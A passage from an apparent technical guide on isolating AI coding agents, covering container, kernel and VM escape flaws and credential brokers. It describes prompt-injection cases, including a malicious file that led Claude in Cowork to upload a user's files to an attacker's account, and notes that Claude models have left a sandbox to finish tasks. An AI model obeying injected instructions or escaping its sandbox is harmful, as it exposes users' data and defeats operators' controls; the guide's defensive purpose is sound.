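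Compatibility is another reason to loosen a container. GitHub's *Security Architecture* notes that many coding agents expect full access to the host and break inside an ordinary container. For these agents, GitHub offers a more permissive mode that lets them read and change the host's home folder. Developers' tools often keep credentials in that folder, so an operator should check it for credentials before using this mode.

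### Flaws in the container runtime

On 5 November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three flaws in runc that allowed a container to take over its host. CNCF (2025), the foundation that looks after Kubernetes, rates each 7.3 out of 10 for severity, and OSV's *CVE-2025-52565* (2025) scores one of them 8.4 on a newer scale. Both scores count as high, but they may understate the danger. Sarai, a runc maintainer, said in a comment quoted by SecurityWeek that the scores reflect the severity for runc itself, and that it would be much higher for Docker or Kubernetes. SecurityWeek found no evidence at the time that attackers had used the flaws.

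To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to influence how a container starts, for example through a malicious image (the packaged files from which a container starts) or a project's build instructions. An agent that always works in one fixed image gives an attacker less opportunity than one that builds and starts containers from project files. The repository agent shouldn't build and start containers from project files on a machine that holds credentials, because an outsider may have written some of those files.

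The maintainers fixed the three flaws in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. According to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), one of them resulted from an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw. As well as updating, CNCF recommends user namespaces and running the container's programs without administrator rights. It describes AppArmor and SELinux, which add rules about what a program may access, as only a partial defence. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws, so switching to either would not have avoided the problem.

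A newer runc flaw is much less serious. Sarai (2026) rates it 3.3 in *CVE-2026-41579*, assuming that it reveals no data. A malicious image could make runc delete files with a particular name on the host or create a few fixed links there. The flaw could affect users of Podman and of containerd, another container manager, but not Docker users. The fixes are in versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3, so an operator who stopped updating after November 2025 doesn't have them.

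The tools around the runtime have flaws too. Operators often copy an agent's results out of its container. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes how a malicious container could exploit Docker's copy command to create or overwrite files elsewhere on the host, and potentially run code there as the user who did the copying. Docker fixed this in Docker Desktop on 10 August 2026. Earlier that year, it had fixed two flaws in Model Runner, its tool for running language models locally. The flaws let a container run code on the host.

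### Flaws in the kernel

A kernel flaw is harder to avoid because every program in a container has to use the kernel. In April 2026, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. It lets an ordinary user become an administrator and can also let code escape from a container. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found it using AI-assisted analysis.

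The runc maintainers sent their advisory to companies that distribute container software about three weeks before publishing it, and Ubuntu had released its fixes by the announcement. Working attack code for Copy Fail, however, was public before many versions of Linux had a fix, according to Docker (2026). Ubuntu still had no kernel patch when Docker wrote about the flaw on 27 May, by which time attackers were already exploiting it. Wiz notes that CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May and gave American federal agencies two weeks to deal with it.

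Operators waiting for a kernel patch could instead update Docker Engine to version 29.4.3 or later, where the default settings stop containers from using the kernel feature that the attack needs. Container settings can therefore block attacks on a particular kernel flaw, but somebody has to know which feature to block, and most operators didn't know on the day of disclosure.

Copy Fail was one of several such flaws in 2026. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities had been published that year by about the end of September. That count doesn't fully support the security company Depthfirst's conclusion that containers are no longer a security boundary, because it covers the entire kernel, including many bugs that code in a container can't reach or use. Another flaw in the article, which the security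 company XBOW found with its AI system, works only if the attacker already has administrative control of the network settings, which most containers don't have.

Still, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw. If a machine holds valuable credentials and runs code from strangers, its operator shouldn't rely on a shared kernel to keep that code away from the credentials.

### What an escape yields

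Suppose the repository agent's operator runs package installation and tests in a container that holds only the database password. The harness and a credential broker run outside the container, on the same host. A malicious package escapes the container and gets administrator rights on the host.

| Credential | Inside the container | After the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Out of reach | Readable in the broker's memory |
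| GitHub token | Out of reach | Readable in the memory of the broker or the build runner |
| Database password | Readable | Readable |
| Cloud role | Out of reach if the operator blocks the metadata service | Available, because code on the host can contact the service |
| Package-publishing token | Out of reach | Readable if the release job runs on this host |

The broker is the most valuable target because it may hold credentials for many agents. Moving it to another machine prevents an attacker who escapes the container from reading its memory, though the attacker may still be able to send it requests in the agent's name. The host may also have a cloud role for its own work, which the operator has to separately remove or restrict to permissions an attacker could safely have.

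An escape also puts later jobs on the same machine at risk. Malicious code with administrator rights can stay on the host after the container is gone and wait for the release job. Running each job on a fresh machine prevents this.

In Kubernetes, each machine runs a program called the kubelet, which manages all the containers on that machine. CNCF warns that an attacker who escapes a container may gain access to the kubelet, use it to control those containers, and could then compromise the whole group of machines. If a company runs its agents and its customer database on the same group of machines, a malicious package installed by an agent could escape its container and reach the database.

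An attacker with administrator rights on the host can also turn off the egress rules if a program on that host enforces them. Rules enforced on a separate machine or in the cloud provider's network would still apply.

### Code that runs outside the sandbox without an escape

An attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox if a program outside it runs the attacker's code. Some reported attacks on Claude Code worked this way, before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration as cautiously as a request from the internet.

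Google fixed a similar flaw in Gemini CLI in April 2026, which had the maximum severity score of 10, according to Google's advisory as reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). When Gemini CLI ran in a build system with nobody present to answer prompts, it automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it. A stranger who wrote those settings, for example in a pull request, could run commands on the machine.

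Novee Security, one of the two companies that found the flaw, reported that the commands ran on the host before the agent's sandbox had started (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Google's advisory doesn't mention the sandbox, but if Novee is right, a stronger sandbox would not have stopped them.

Gemini CLI now ignores a project's settings in this mode until the operator explicitly trusts the folder. The fix is in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and in version 0.1.22 of the GitHub action that runs it. By default the action downloads the latest Gemini CLI, so operators who pin an older version have to update it themselves. If a project handles text or code from outsiders, the operator has to harden its workflow before trusting the folder. Turning trust back on just to make a broken job work would restore the original risk.

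The same update fixed a fault in the mode that approves every action automatically. Operators could list the commands the agent was allowed to run, but Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list in this mode, so allowing one harmless command allowed every command.

Code in a sandbox can also change a file that a program outside will later trust. vuln.today (2026) lists a severity-10 flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.2 that let code escape its Linux sandbox if it could write to Claude Code's settings folder. Docker Sandboxes, which runs each coding agent in a microVM, had a related problem. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, the product ran some git commands on the host using the git settings in the project folder. An agent that could change that folder could put a command in those settings, and git would later run it on the user's computer. Docker fixed this in version 0.50.0.

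The repository agent's operator can keep the GitHub token away from the agent by having a separate step submit the changes after the agent has finished. But if that step runs git in the agent's folder, git may obey settings that a malicious package has changed, which could expose the token. The step should instead copy the changed source files into a fresh download of the repository and submit them from there. A programmer should also check any change to the agent's own settings files before merging it, because the harness may load them the next night before any sandbox exists.

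Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox by design. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox. Operators who leave an agent unattended should disable unsandboxed commands where the product allows it.

### Stronger and weaker sandboxes

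Sandboxes differ mainly in how much an attacker has to break to get out. They also have to contain the model itself, because Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task.

| Type | What has to fail | Start-up and compatibility | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, the runtime or the configuration | Starts quickly; runs most Linux software, though some coding agents break | GitHub's agents in its automation service |
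| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The host's kernel or the sandbox's rules | Very little delay; uses the programs already on the computer | Claude Code |
| gVisor | gVisor, and usually the restrictions around it | Starts like a container; some software runs slowly or not at all | Code execution in claude.ai |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor or a service the host runs for it | Has to start a small kernel; needs support from the processor | Docker Sandboxes |
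| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor or a service the host runs for it | Slowest to start; uses the most memory | Claude Cowork |

Seatbelt is part of macOS, and bubblewrap is a Linux tool that uses some of the same kernel features as containers. Both restrict a program without giving it a separate system to run in, so an agent can use the developer's own compilers and other tools. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files outside the project but blocks them from changing those files or using the network. A command can therefore read a credential in the user's home folder without escaping the sandbox. The network block makes the credential harder to send out, but an operator should also forbid the agent to read files that hold credentials.

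gVisor is a program that takes over much of the kernel's work. When code in the container asks to open a file, gVisor handles the request and makes only a limited set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker who knows a flaw in the Linux kernel often can't use it, because the request that would trigger it never gets there. The cost is that gVisor has to imitate Linux, and it doesn't do so perfectly. Programs that make many small requests to the kernel also tend to run more slowly.

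An attacker who uses Copy Fail in a microVM or a full virtual machine takes over only that machine's kernel and remains inside the virtual machine. Experts cited by Cybernews therefore suggest running untrusted code in microVMs. If the operator has kept all credentials out of the virtual machine, the attacker finds little to steal. In Claude Cowork, for example, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the agent's code can access only the folders the user has shared.

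A virtual machine brings practical problems, too. Anthropic originally ran all of Cowork's agent inside one, so users couldn't use Cowork at all if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside, which it considers nearly as safe. A virtual machine also hides the agent's activity inside it from a company's monitoring software.

### How virtual machines fail

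An agent in a virtual machine still needs to exchange files and network traffic with the outside through programs on the host, and most of the known failures are in those programs. stack.watch lists 12 flaws in Docker Sandboxes in 2026. Their descriptions concern services such as file sharing, copying, network rules and credential handling, and none involves the agent's code breaking the processor's separation of the virtual machine's memory from the host's.

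The most serious flaw, rated 9.4 for severity, was in Docker Sandboxes' file-sharing service on macOS. It let a malicious program in the microVM read or change the user's files outside the shared folder, including any that held credentials. CESNET's *Docker opravuje kritickou a vysoce závažnou zranitelnost v produktu Docker Sandboxes* traces this flaw back to version 0.28.0. Another flaw, rated 8.7, let a program in the microVM connect to host services that it should not have been able to reach.

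Docker fixed both flaws on 7 September in version 0.42.0, according to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Users who couldn't update were told to let the agent work on its own copy of the project and to share no writable folders with it. These are good defaults even when there is no known flaw.

A third flaw in the product affected folders that Docker let users share as read-only. Only the system inside the microVM enforced this restriction, and code running there could get around it. The host has to enforce any limit that should still hold after an attacker takes over the virtual machine.

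Kata Containers, a tool that gives each container its own virtual machine, had a comparable weakness. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера* describes a flaw in Kata's file-sharing program on the host that could let an administrator inside the container run code as the host's administrator. Kata's developers fixed it in version 3.31.0. Similarly, the hypervisors and gVisor that Anthropic uses have been dependable, but a proxy it wrote itself failed.

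Established parts of virtual machine systems can also have serious flaws. In October 2026, Linux's developers fixed a flaw called PwnEscape in the way the host's kernel handles network traffic from virtual machines. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* gives its severity as 9.3. Paulos Yibelo, who found the flaw, demonstrated that code in a virtual machine could repeatedly read small pieces of the host's memory. He also claims to have changed kernel memory in his laboratory, which would be a step towards controlling the host. *Linux patches PwnEscape KVM vulnerability* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported the fix on 19 October, when some Linux distributions had not yet released it to their users.

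A broker in a second virtual machine is safer if that machine runs on different hardware from the agent's. On shared hardware, a flaw like PwnEscape could expose data that the host is handling for the broker. For most companies, running the two virtual machines on shared hardware is still less risky than running the broker in a container next to the agent, because attackers have found far more ways out of containers than out of virtual machines.

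### Which measures stop the theft

| Measure | Effect on theft after an escape |
|---|---|
| Keeping the broker and other credentials off the agent's host | Blocks theft of those credentials from the host |
| A microVM or full virtual machine with no credentials inside | Blocks escapes through the container runtime and the guest's kernel, but not through flaws in the hypervisor or the host's services |
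| No privileged mode and no access to Docker Engine | Block escapes through those settings |
| Updating the kernel, the runtime and the sandbox | Blocks known flaws |
| Loading no settings from an untrusted project | Blocks commands in those settings from running before the sandbox starts |
| gVisor | Blocks many kernel flaws, but not all |
| User namespaces and programs without administrator rights | Block some escapes and limit what others yield |
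| A new host for each job | Hinders later theft, but not theft during the job |
| Egress control on the same host | Hinders it until the attacker gets administrator rights |
| Model training and approval prompts | No effect on a package that exploits a flaw |
| A stronger sandbox when a program outside it runs the attacker's code | No effect |

For the repository agent, a microVM is worth the extra start-up time. The job runs once a night, so nobody is waiting for it, and it installs new code from strangers on every run. The operator should share only a copy of the project with the microVM and keep the broker on another host.

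## Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment

The repository agent has to call its model and download code from GitHub even when its sandbox contains no credentials for either. A credential broker makes this possible by adding the credential to each request after the request leaves the sandbox.

### One request through a broker

Suppose the repository agent runs in a microVM, the broker runs on another host, and the agent wants to read a package's release notes through GitHub's API:

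1. A program in the sandbox prepares the request. The environment variable that would normally hold the GitHub token holds a placeholder, and the program copies it into the authorisation header.
2. The request goes to the broker, because the sandbox has no other route out.
3. The broker checks whether its rules allow the request and whether GitHub may receive this credential.
4. The broker opens an encrypted connection to GitHub and verifies GitHub's identity, so that it doesn't give the token to an impostor.
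5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request.
6. The broker removes any copies of the token it finds in GitHub's response and passes the rest to the sandbox.

If a malicious package reads the variable, it gets only the placeholder.

Some programs won't start without a credential, and some check its format before they send anything. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (2026), a guide to agents on Google's Gemini API, gets GitHub's command-line tool to run by setting the token to "dummy". Varlock's *Credential proxy*, which documents a broker for a developer's own computer, uses a placeholder shaped like a real key for the payment company Stripe, because Stripe's software checks the format.

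Other brokers need no placeholder. In a demonstration in ZenML's *Credential Proxy*, the request leaves the agent's machine without a token and the proxy adds the whole header. AWF's *Authentication Architecture*, documentation for the firewall that GitHub puts around its agents, describes a broker that deletes any login header the agent sends and adds its own. Deleting the agent's header stops an injected instruction from making the agent log in with an attacker's credential.

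The broker has to check responses because some services repeat the request, including the token, in error messages. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, Docker's proxy checks for user-defined credentials by looking for the secret and three common encodings of it. If the proxy can't read the response's format, it returns an error in place of the response. Varlock's broker lets large or compressed responses through unchecked. Neither product catches every altered copy, so an operator shouldn't bind a credential to a service that is likely to send it back.

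### Changing encrypted traffic

Most services accept requests over HTTPS, which encrypts them using the TLS protocol. When a client connects, the service presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular key belongs to, say, api.github.com. The client accepts the certificate if it trusts the certificate authority that signed it. An ordinary proxy relays the encrypted data but cannot read or change the header inside.

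To change the header, the broker has to be one end of the agent's encrypted connection. The operator creates a private certificate authority and configures the programs in the sandbox to trust it. When the agent connects to api.github.com, the broker presents a certificate for that name, issued by the private authority, and decrypts the request. It then opens a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub and checks GitHub's certificate against the usual public authorities.

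The operator has to trust the broker a great deal, because the broker can read everything that passes through it, including prompts and private code. Programs in the sandbox can no longer check that they have reached the real service, so they depend on the broker to do it. Varlock's broker does not add a credential to a request if the connection is unencrypted or the service lacks a publicly trusted certificate.

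The private authority's signing key needs as much protection as the credentials, because anyone who has it can impersonate any website to the programs that trust the authority. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* describes another broker that runs on a developer's own computer and keeps this key where the sandboxed agent can't read it. On macOS, some programs ignore the sandbox's certificate settings, so Infisical also asks the user to trust the private authority outside the sandbox. Anyone who stole the key could then impersonate websites to the user's other programs too.

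Interception doesn't work for every program. Some accept only a certificate their developers built in, and some use protocols the broker can't handle. Varlock's broker, for example, can't add credentials to WebSocket connections, which programs use to exchange messages continuously.

AWF sets the model service's address to that of GitHub's broker for model requests, on a private network. The agent sends its request there unencrypted, so the broker doesn't need a private certificate authority to read it. The broker then adds the key and makes the encrypted connection to the model company. This works because the common software for calling models lets users change the service's address.

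### Closing the other routes out

Developers often direct traffic to a proxy through environment variables, but a program can ignore these. The proxy controls outbound traffic reliably only if the operating system or the network blocks every other route. In GitHub's design, firewall rules send web traffic from the agent's container to a proxy that permits only listed domains. The set-up process drops its permission to change those rules before it starts the agent. On Linux, Infisical normally runs the agent without any network interface and gives it a single local connection to the broker.

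Infisical also turns off DNS, the system that translates names such as api.github.com into network addresses. The agent doesn't need it, since the broker looks up the address. With DNS on, attackers could send data out by hiding it in lookups. Turning it off also exposes mistakes, because a program that ignores the proxy fails immediately.

If Linux blocks this private network, Infisical prints a warning and gives the agent ordinary network access. A developer may see the warning, but an unattended job should stop rather than continue with that access.

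Operators also need to know which domains are permitted beyond the ones they list. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* reports that in April 2026, when an operator listed one domain, seven were allowed, because Anthropic had added six for its own services.

### Why three conditions must hold together

A broker keeps a credential from the agent only if the sandbox contains no readable copy and the broker adds the credential only to requests for named destinations. The broker can control what else leaves the sandbox only if all outbound traffic passes through the broker.

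An attacker can bypass the broker if a readable copy of the credential remains in the agent's environment. Suppose the operator moves the repository agent's GitHub access to a broker but forgets the token that the checkout step saved in the project folder. A malicious package can read that token and put it in the agent's proposed change, which leaves the environment through an approved service. Infisical reduces this risk by removing environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN or PASSWORD, and by blocking the folders where common tools store credentials. It would still let the agent read the .env file with the database password, because it is in the project folder.

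If the sandbox can also reach the network without going through the broker, the brokered credential is still safe, because those requests carry only the placeholder. But everything else is exposed. The agent can read private code through the broker and then send it to any address, and a malicious package can send out any forgotten credential it finds. The sandbox may also be able to reach the cloud metadata service, which would issue credentials the operator thought the sandbox didn't have.

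If the broker adds the credential to requests for any destination, an injected instruction can steal it by making the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's server. OpenAI, whose hosted agents also use placeholders, controls this with one list of hosts that the sandbox may contact and another of hosts that may receive a particular credential. The repository agent, for example, has to contact PyPI, but PyPI doesn't need the GitHub token.

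The broker's rules should also specify where in the request the credential may go. Docker replaces user-defined placeholders only in chosen headers, while Anthropic lets operators allow replacement in the body as well. If the agent posted a comment containing the placeholder, a broker that replaces placeholders in the body would insert the real token, and the service would publish it. Operators should limit replacement to headers unless a service requires the credential in the body.

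### GitHub: trusted containers on one machine

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents in GitHub's automation service, adds three trusted containers around the agent: a firewall, an API proxy that holds the key for the model, and an MCP gateway that holds the credentials for tool servers. The gateway starts each tool server in its own container. The API proxy's traffic also goes through the firewall, so a flaw in the proxy shouldn't let an attacker send the key to an arbitrary server.

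GitHub acknowledges that this design relies on the machine's kernel, its container runtime and the trusted containers themselves. The MCP gateway is a particularly valuable target. It needs access to Docker Engine to start the tool servers, so an attacker who took it over could probably control the whole machine. GitHub also notes that the API proxy doesn't distinguish between callers in the agent's container, so a malicious package there can use the model at the company's expense.

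GitHub also gives the agent only read access while it runs, so the agent has to queue changes such as comments and pull requests. After it finishes, GitHub filters the queue, for example by removing secrets or allowing at most three pull requests, and a second AI agent checks for leaks and malicious code. A separate job with write access then makes the changes that pass. An injected instruction can still influence what the agent queues, but it can't make the agent use the write token directly.

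GitHub aimed to give agents no secrets, but AWF's documentation shows a GitHub token in the agent's container. A library removes the token from the environment after a program first reads it, but the program keeps a copy in memory. The operator should give the token read-only access.

### Managed Agents: a vault, a proxy and the git token

Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps tool credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy uses a token for that session to fetch the right credential, then calls the service. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says each of these credentials works with one MCP server's address, and the API never returns its secret value.

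Anyone with an API key for a workspace can start a session with any vault in that workspace, so the vault does not stop one user from using another's credentials. *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review from April 2026, gives the example of Bob starting a session with Alice's vault and reading her Notion documents through the agent, without ever seeing her token. A company with several users therefore needs its own program to start sessions and choose each user's vault.

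Anthropic handles git access separately. It originally wrote that it uses the token to download the repository and then configures the local git remote, the address git uses to send and receive changes, to use it. Anthropic left unclear whether the address itself contains the token. Git normally stores that address in a text file in the project folder, so if it did, any code in the sandbox could read the token, even if the agent never handled it.

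Anthropic's current guide, *Accessing GitHub*, explains how to supply and replace the token, but not where the service keeps it. A more detailed developer reference, *Managed Agents*, states that the token never enters the container and that a git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after the request has left the container. If so, code in the container can't read the token. The reference appears to be Anthropic's, but the available copy comes from a third party's software package, so a company should confirm the claim before relying on it. The company can check this by starting a session with a token for an empty repository and looking for the token in git's settings.

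Anthropic later added placeholder keys for command-line tools. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the service adds the real key at the network boundary, and only for approved domains. If a key leaks and the operator replaces it, running sessions use the new one on their next call. An existing OpenAI sandbox, by contrast, keeps the old credential, so the operator has to start a new session to use the new one.

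### Docker Sandboxes: a proxy on the user's computer

Docker Sandboxes runs the broker on the host, outside the agent's microVM. The host normally keeps the credentials in its operating system's password store, and the sandbox receives a placeholder, which Docker calls a sentinel value. On a Linux server without a password store, Docker saves the credentials in an ordinary file, so an operator shouldn't run untrusted code under the same user account outside the sandbox.

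Docker adds its stored credentials only to HTTPS requests. It forwards unencrypted requests without them and blocks unencrypted OAuth token exchanges.

OAuth needs special treatment because the service sends a new token back in its response. Docker's proxy normally keeps that token on the host and gives the sandbox a placeholder. But a kit, which is a set of settings for an agent, can turn on a passthrough option that sends the real token into the sandbox, where a malicious package could steal it. Users should check for this option before they install a kit.

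Kits that don't come with the product also need approval for each credential and for the domains that may receive it. If a credential hasn't been approved, Docker starts an unattended job's sandbox without it, so the repository agent's operator would have to record the approval beforehand.

Docker can also get a credential by running a command on the host, such as one that queries a password manager. The program that this command runs is outside the sandbox and has the user's permissions, so Docker tells users to keep the program and its settings out of any folder the agent can change.

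### Choosing where the broker runs and what it allows

A broker on the agent's machine is easier to set up. Infisical's broker starts and stops with the agent and uses the developer's login, but it depends on the sandbox to keep the agent out of the broker's memory. Varlock's broker runs under the same user account as the agent and doesn't add a sandbox by default. According to its documentation, a determined agent could get the secrets directly from their source. The repository agent's broker should therefore stay on another host.

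A broker that serves several sandboxes has to identify which one sent each request, or one agent could use another's credentials. Each sandbox may therefore need its own credential for the broker. Pluto Security found such a token in a Managed Agents sandbox. Any process there could read it, but the proxy rejected it when the researchers tried it from another container, so a thief could do little with a stolen copy.

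The simplest rule sends a credential to a whole host. Anthropic's rules, for example, name hosts but not individual paths. Under such a rule, an agent whose GitHub token can write to a repository can make any change the token permits. Narrower rules cover individual operations. In NVIDIA's *Set Up a Sandbox of Claude Code with a Custom GitHub Policy*, the proxy lets Claude Code read from GitHub's API but blocks its attempt to upload a file.

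Such rules require a broker that can read the traffic and an operator who understands the service. Git, for instance, uses the same type of web request to download and upload changes, so the rule must also check the address. The operator should also limit the token's permissions, because GitHub will enforce those even if the broker's rule is wrong.

A general proxy supports the programs an agent already uses, but it lets the agent make any request its rules allow. A purpose-built tool outside the sandbox can offer a single operation, such as proposing a change to one repository. Somebody has to write that tool and make it check every input, because an attacker may have influenced the model that supplied the input. The extra work makes most sense for operations that could do serious damage.

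### Credentials that do not fit a web proxy

Replacing text in a header works for API keys and most tokens, but not for credentials used in a calculation or for services that don't use web requests.

Most databases have their own protocols, and with many of them the client never sends the password. It uses the password to calculate an answer to the server's challenge, so a broker can't simply replace a placeholder with the real password. Instead, the operator can use a database proxy that logs in with the real password, or a tool that runs only approved queries. For the repository agent's tests, it is easier to start a database inside the sandbox with made-up data and a password that gives access to nothing else. This also works in Infisical's sandbox, where the agent can't connect to a database running elsewhere on the same computer.

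Infisical doesn't support SSH and recommends git over HTTPS with a brokered token. It also blocks access to ssh-agent, a program (not an AI agent) that holds private keys and signs logins on request. Docker, by contrast, forwards these signing requests to the host by default, although newer kits must opt in. The private key stays on the host, but any code in the sandbox can request signatures. It could use them to log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network rules allow, or to sign code changes in the user's name. The bug-fixing agent's operator should use HTTPS if the code server supports it, and otherwise load only a key that works for one repository.

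If software in the sandbox signs an AWS request with a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and replacing the placeholder afterwards doesn't correct it. OpenAI advises customers to keep signing credentials in their own application and offer the operation to the agent as a tool. A broker could also re-sign the request with the real key, but it would have to follow the cloud provider's signing rules. For a few files, the operator can give the agent pre-signed links. These are bearer credentials, but each allows only one operation on one file until it expires.

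A client that uses a certificate proves that it holds the matching private key when it sets up the encrypted connection. A broker can do this for the agent only if it supports client certificates and makes its own connection to the service, instead of just relaying the agent's traffic. Every request on that connection then has the certificate's authority, so the broker needs rules about which requests to send over it.

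Session cookies are difficult to keep outside the agent's environment because the website creates them during login and sends them to the browser. If the browser runs in the sandbox, the cookie is there too, where other code might read it. A broker could keep the cookie and give the browser a placeholder, as Docker does with OAuth tokens, but websites also use scripts in the page to create and change cookies.

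Running the browser outside the agent's environment is usually simpler. Anthropic's hosted agents can control browsers through the companies Browserbase and KERNEL, with the browser service's key kept in the vault. For the supplier's dashboard, a person could log in to a remote browser and then let the bug-fixing agent use it. The operator would have to make sure the agent's browser commands can't read cookies, and should choose an account that can only view data.

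### A setup for the repository agent

The repository agent's operator could combine these methods as follows:

| Credential | Where the operator keeps it | What code in the sandbox can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model API key | Broker on another host | Call the model |
| GitHub token for reading | Broker on another host | Read this repository |
| GitHub token for writing | A separate job that starts after the agent finishes | Leave proposed changes for that job to check and submit |
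| Database password | The sandbox | Read and change made-up test data |
| Cloud role | A storage tool outside the sandbox | Read and save files in one folder |
| Package-publishing token | The release job | Nothing, if the two jobs share no files or machines |

The setup uses two GitHub tokens instead of one so that an injected instruction can't change the repository during the run. The job that submits the changes still has to start from a fresh download of the repository.

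## What can still go wrong when the agent holds no credentials

The strongest argument for a broker is that a secret can't leak from a sandbox that doesn't contain it. Anthropic adds that this prevents leaks whether they would be caused by a user, an attacker or a model that finds an unexpected way to finish its task.

It is almost true by definition that credentials can't be stolen from an agent that doesn't hold them. An operator who relies on this doesn't have to estimate a failure rate, as they would with most other defences, such as model training, classifiers and approval prompts, which only make theft less likely. If the repository agent had installed the malicious agent-framework package in the brokered setup, the code would have found only placeholders and the password to a database of made-up data. Likewise, the agent that received the prompt the Anthropic employee pasted in would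 have had no AWS credentials to send.

Saying that an agent holds no credentials means only that the values of certain credentials are kept out of its sandbox. The agent can still use those credentials through the broker, and the sandbox still contains other data. New credentials can arrive during the run, and an attacker may be able to reach those held by the broker and neighbouring jobs.

### Harmful requests that the broker allows

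A broker checks where a request is going and whether the rules permit it, but has no information about why the agent sent it. If an injected instruction makes the agent ask for something harmful that the rules allow, the broker adds the credential as usual. The repository agent's permissions look modest, but an attacker could find a use for each of them:

| What the agent may do | Harmful use | What limits the damage |
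|---|---|---|
| Call the model | Do the attacker's work at the company's expense | A spending limit |
| Read the repository | Send private code out through an approved site | Rules on what each site may receive |
| Propose changes | Weaken the release script or add a hostile package | A programmer's review |
| Save files in one storage folder | Replace good files with bad ones | Earlier versions that the agent can't delete |

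This kind of misuse is hard to spot afterwards. Anthropic warns that once a malicious tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The agent's own records may contain more than the service's log. According to *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, Anthropic's hosted service records every tool call with its arguments and results. An investigator could find the malicious text there and see what the agent did next, but would first need a reason to look.

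It is better to remove harmful operations in advance. Managed Agents lets an operator decide, for each MCP tool, whether the agent may use it freely, only with a person's approval, or never. In the review's example, an agent for the note-taking service Notion can read pages freely, needs approval to create them and can't delete them. The repository agent runs at night, when nobody is there to approve requests, so its operator would have to either allow a tool or block it. Per-tool permissions also work poorly for a tool that can run any database query, because the same permission covers both harmless and destructive queries.

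### Files that left through Anthropic's own API

In Claude Cowork, the agent's virtual machine can contact only approved addresses. These must include api.anthropic.com, because the product needs Anthropic's API to work. Someone outside the company showed Anthropic that an attacker could use this address to get files out.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through a part of the API that stores files. The proxy let the request through because the destination was on the approved list.

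The malicious file supplied a credential, so the attacker didn't need to steal one. If the shared folder had contained a .env file, the attacker could have taken its passwords the same way.

Anthropic had treated its list of approved addresses, or allowlist, as a list of places Claude could safely contact. It now treats each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Anthropic's API answers questions and also stores files for anyone with an account. A rule that checks only the address can't distinguish the user's account from the attacker's.

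The fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only requests carrying the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects those that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data on the agent's behalf. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers, because the attacker's key was valid and a Cowork request looks the same there as any other customer's.

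If the check runs inside the virtual machine, code that gains administrator rights there may be able to interfere with it. Docker's read-only folders failed for a similar reason. An operator who builds a similar system could run the proxy on the host, which can also identify the virtual machine that sent a request.

The repository agent's broker needs the same kind of rule for GitHub. It should delete any login header the agent supplies and add its own, as GitHub's broker does for model requests. A package registry may accept uploads at the same address that serves downloads, so the rules should allow only downloads.

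These rules make sure that the agent uses the right account, but that account may still be able to publish. In Comment and Control, the agents posted stolen credentials under the project's own identity, so the operator still has to check what the agent publishes.

### Credentials that come back in

A sandbox that starts without credentials may still receive one in a service's response. A broker can search each response for the credential it just sent, but not for one that the service has just created.

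Suppose an operator lets an agent manage a cloud account through a broker. If the agent asks for a new access key, the cloud provider returns the key in its response. The broker has never held this key, so searching the response for known secrets won't find it. Code in the sandbox can then copy the key, which works without the broker. Reading a password from a cloud vault exposes the password in the same way.

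The operator should deny these operations in the account's permissions as well as in the broker's rules. If the agent's work requires a new credential, a tool outside the sandbox can request and store it, then give the agent only a name or placeholder for it. Docker's proxy normally handles new OAuth tokens this way.

Logs can also put credentials within the agent's reach. LiteLLM can run as a gateway, a server that holds a company's keys for several model providers and forwards requests to them. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM said its gateway could log complete authorisation headers when a customer's own safety check returned the whole request, because the gateway saved the returned request with the check's result. The headers could also reach monitoring systems, where more people could read them. LiteLLM says it does not know how long the fault lasted.

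The bug-fixing agent reads error logs as part of its job, so a key in those logs would enter its prompt even if its broker worked perfectly. Old keys in a repository's history and passwords that programmers paste into their requests can enter the prompt just as easily.

Everything in the prompt also goes to the company that runs the model, sometimes through a reseller. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, tested what happens to secrets sent this way. He made nearly two million requests to AI services and added fake credentials, private links and other traceable items to the prompts. He sent each secret only once, to one provider, so any later use would point to the route it had taken.

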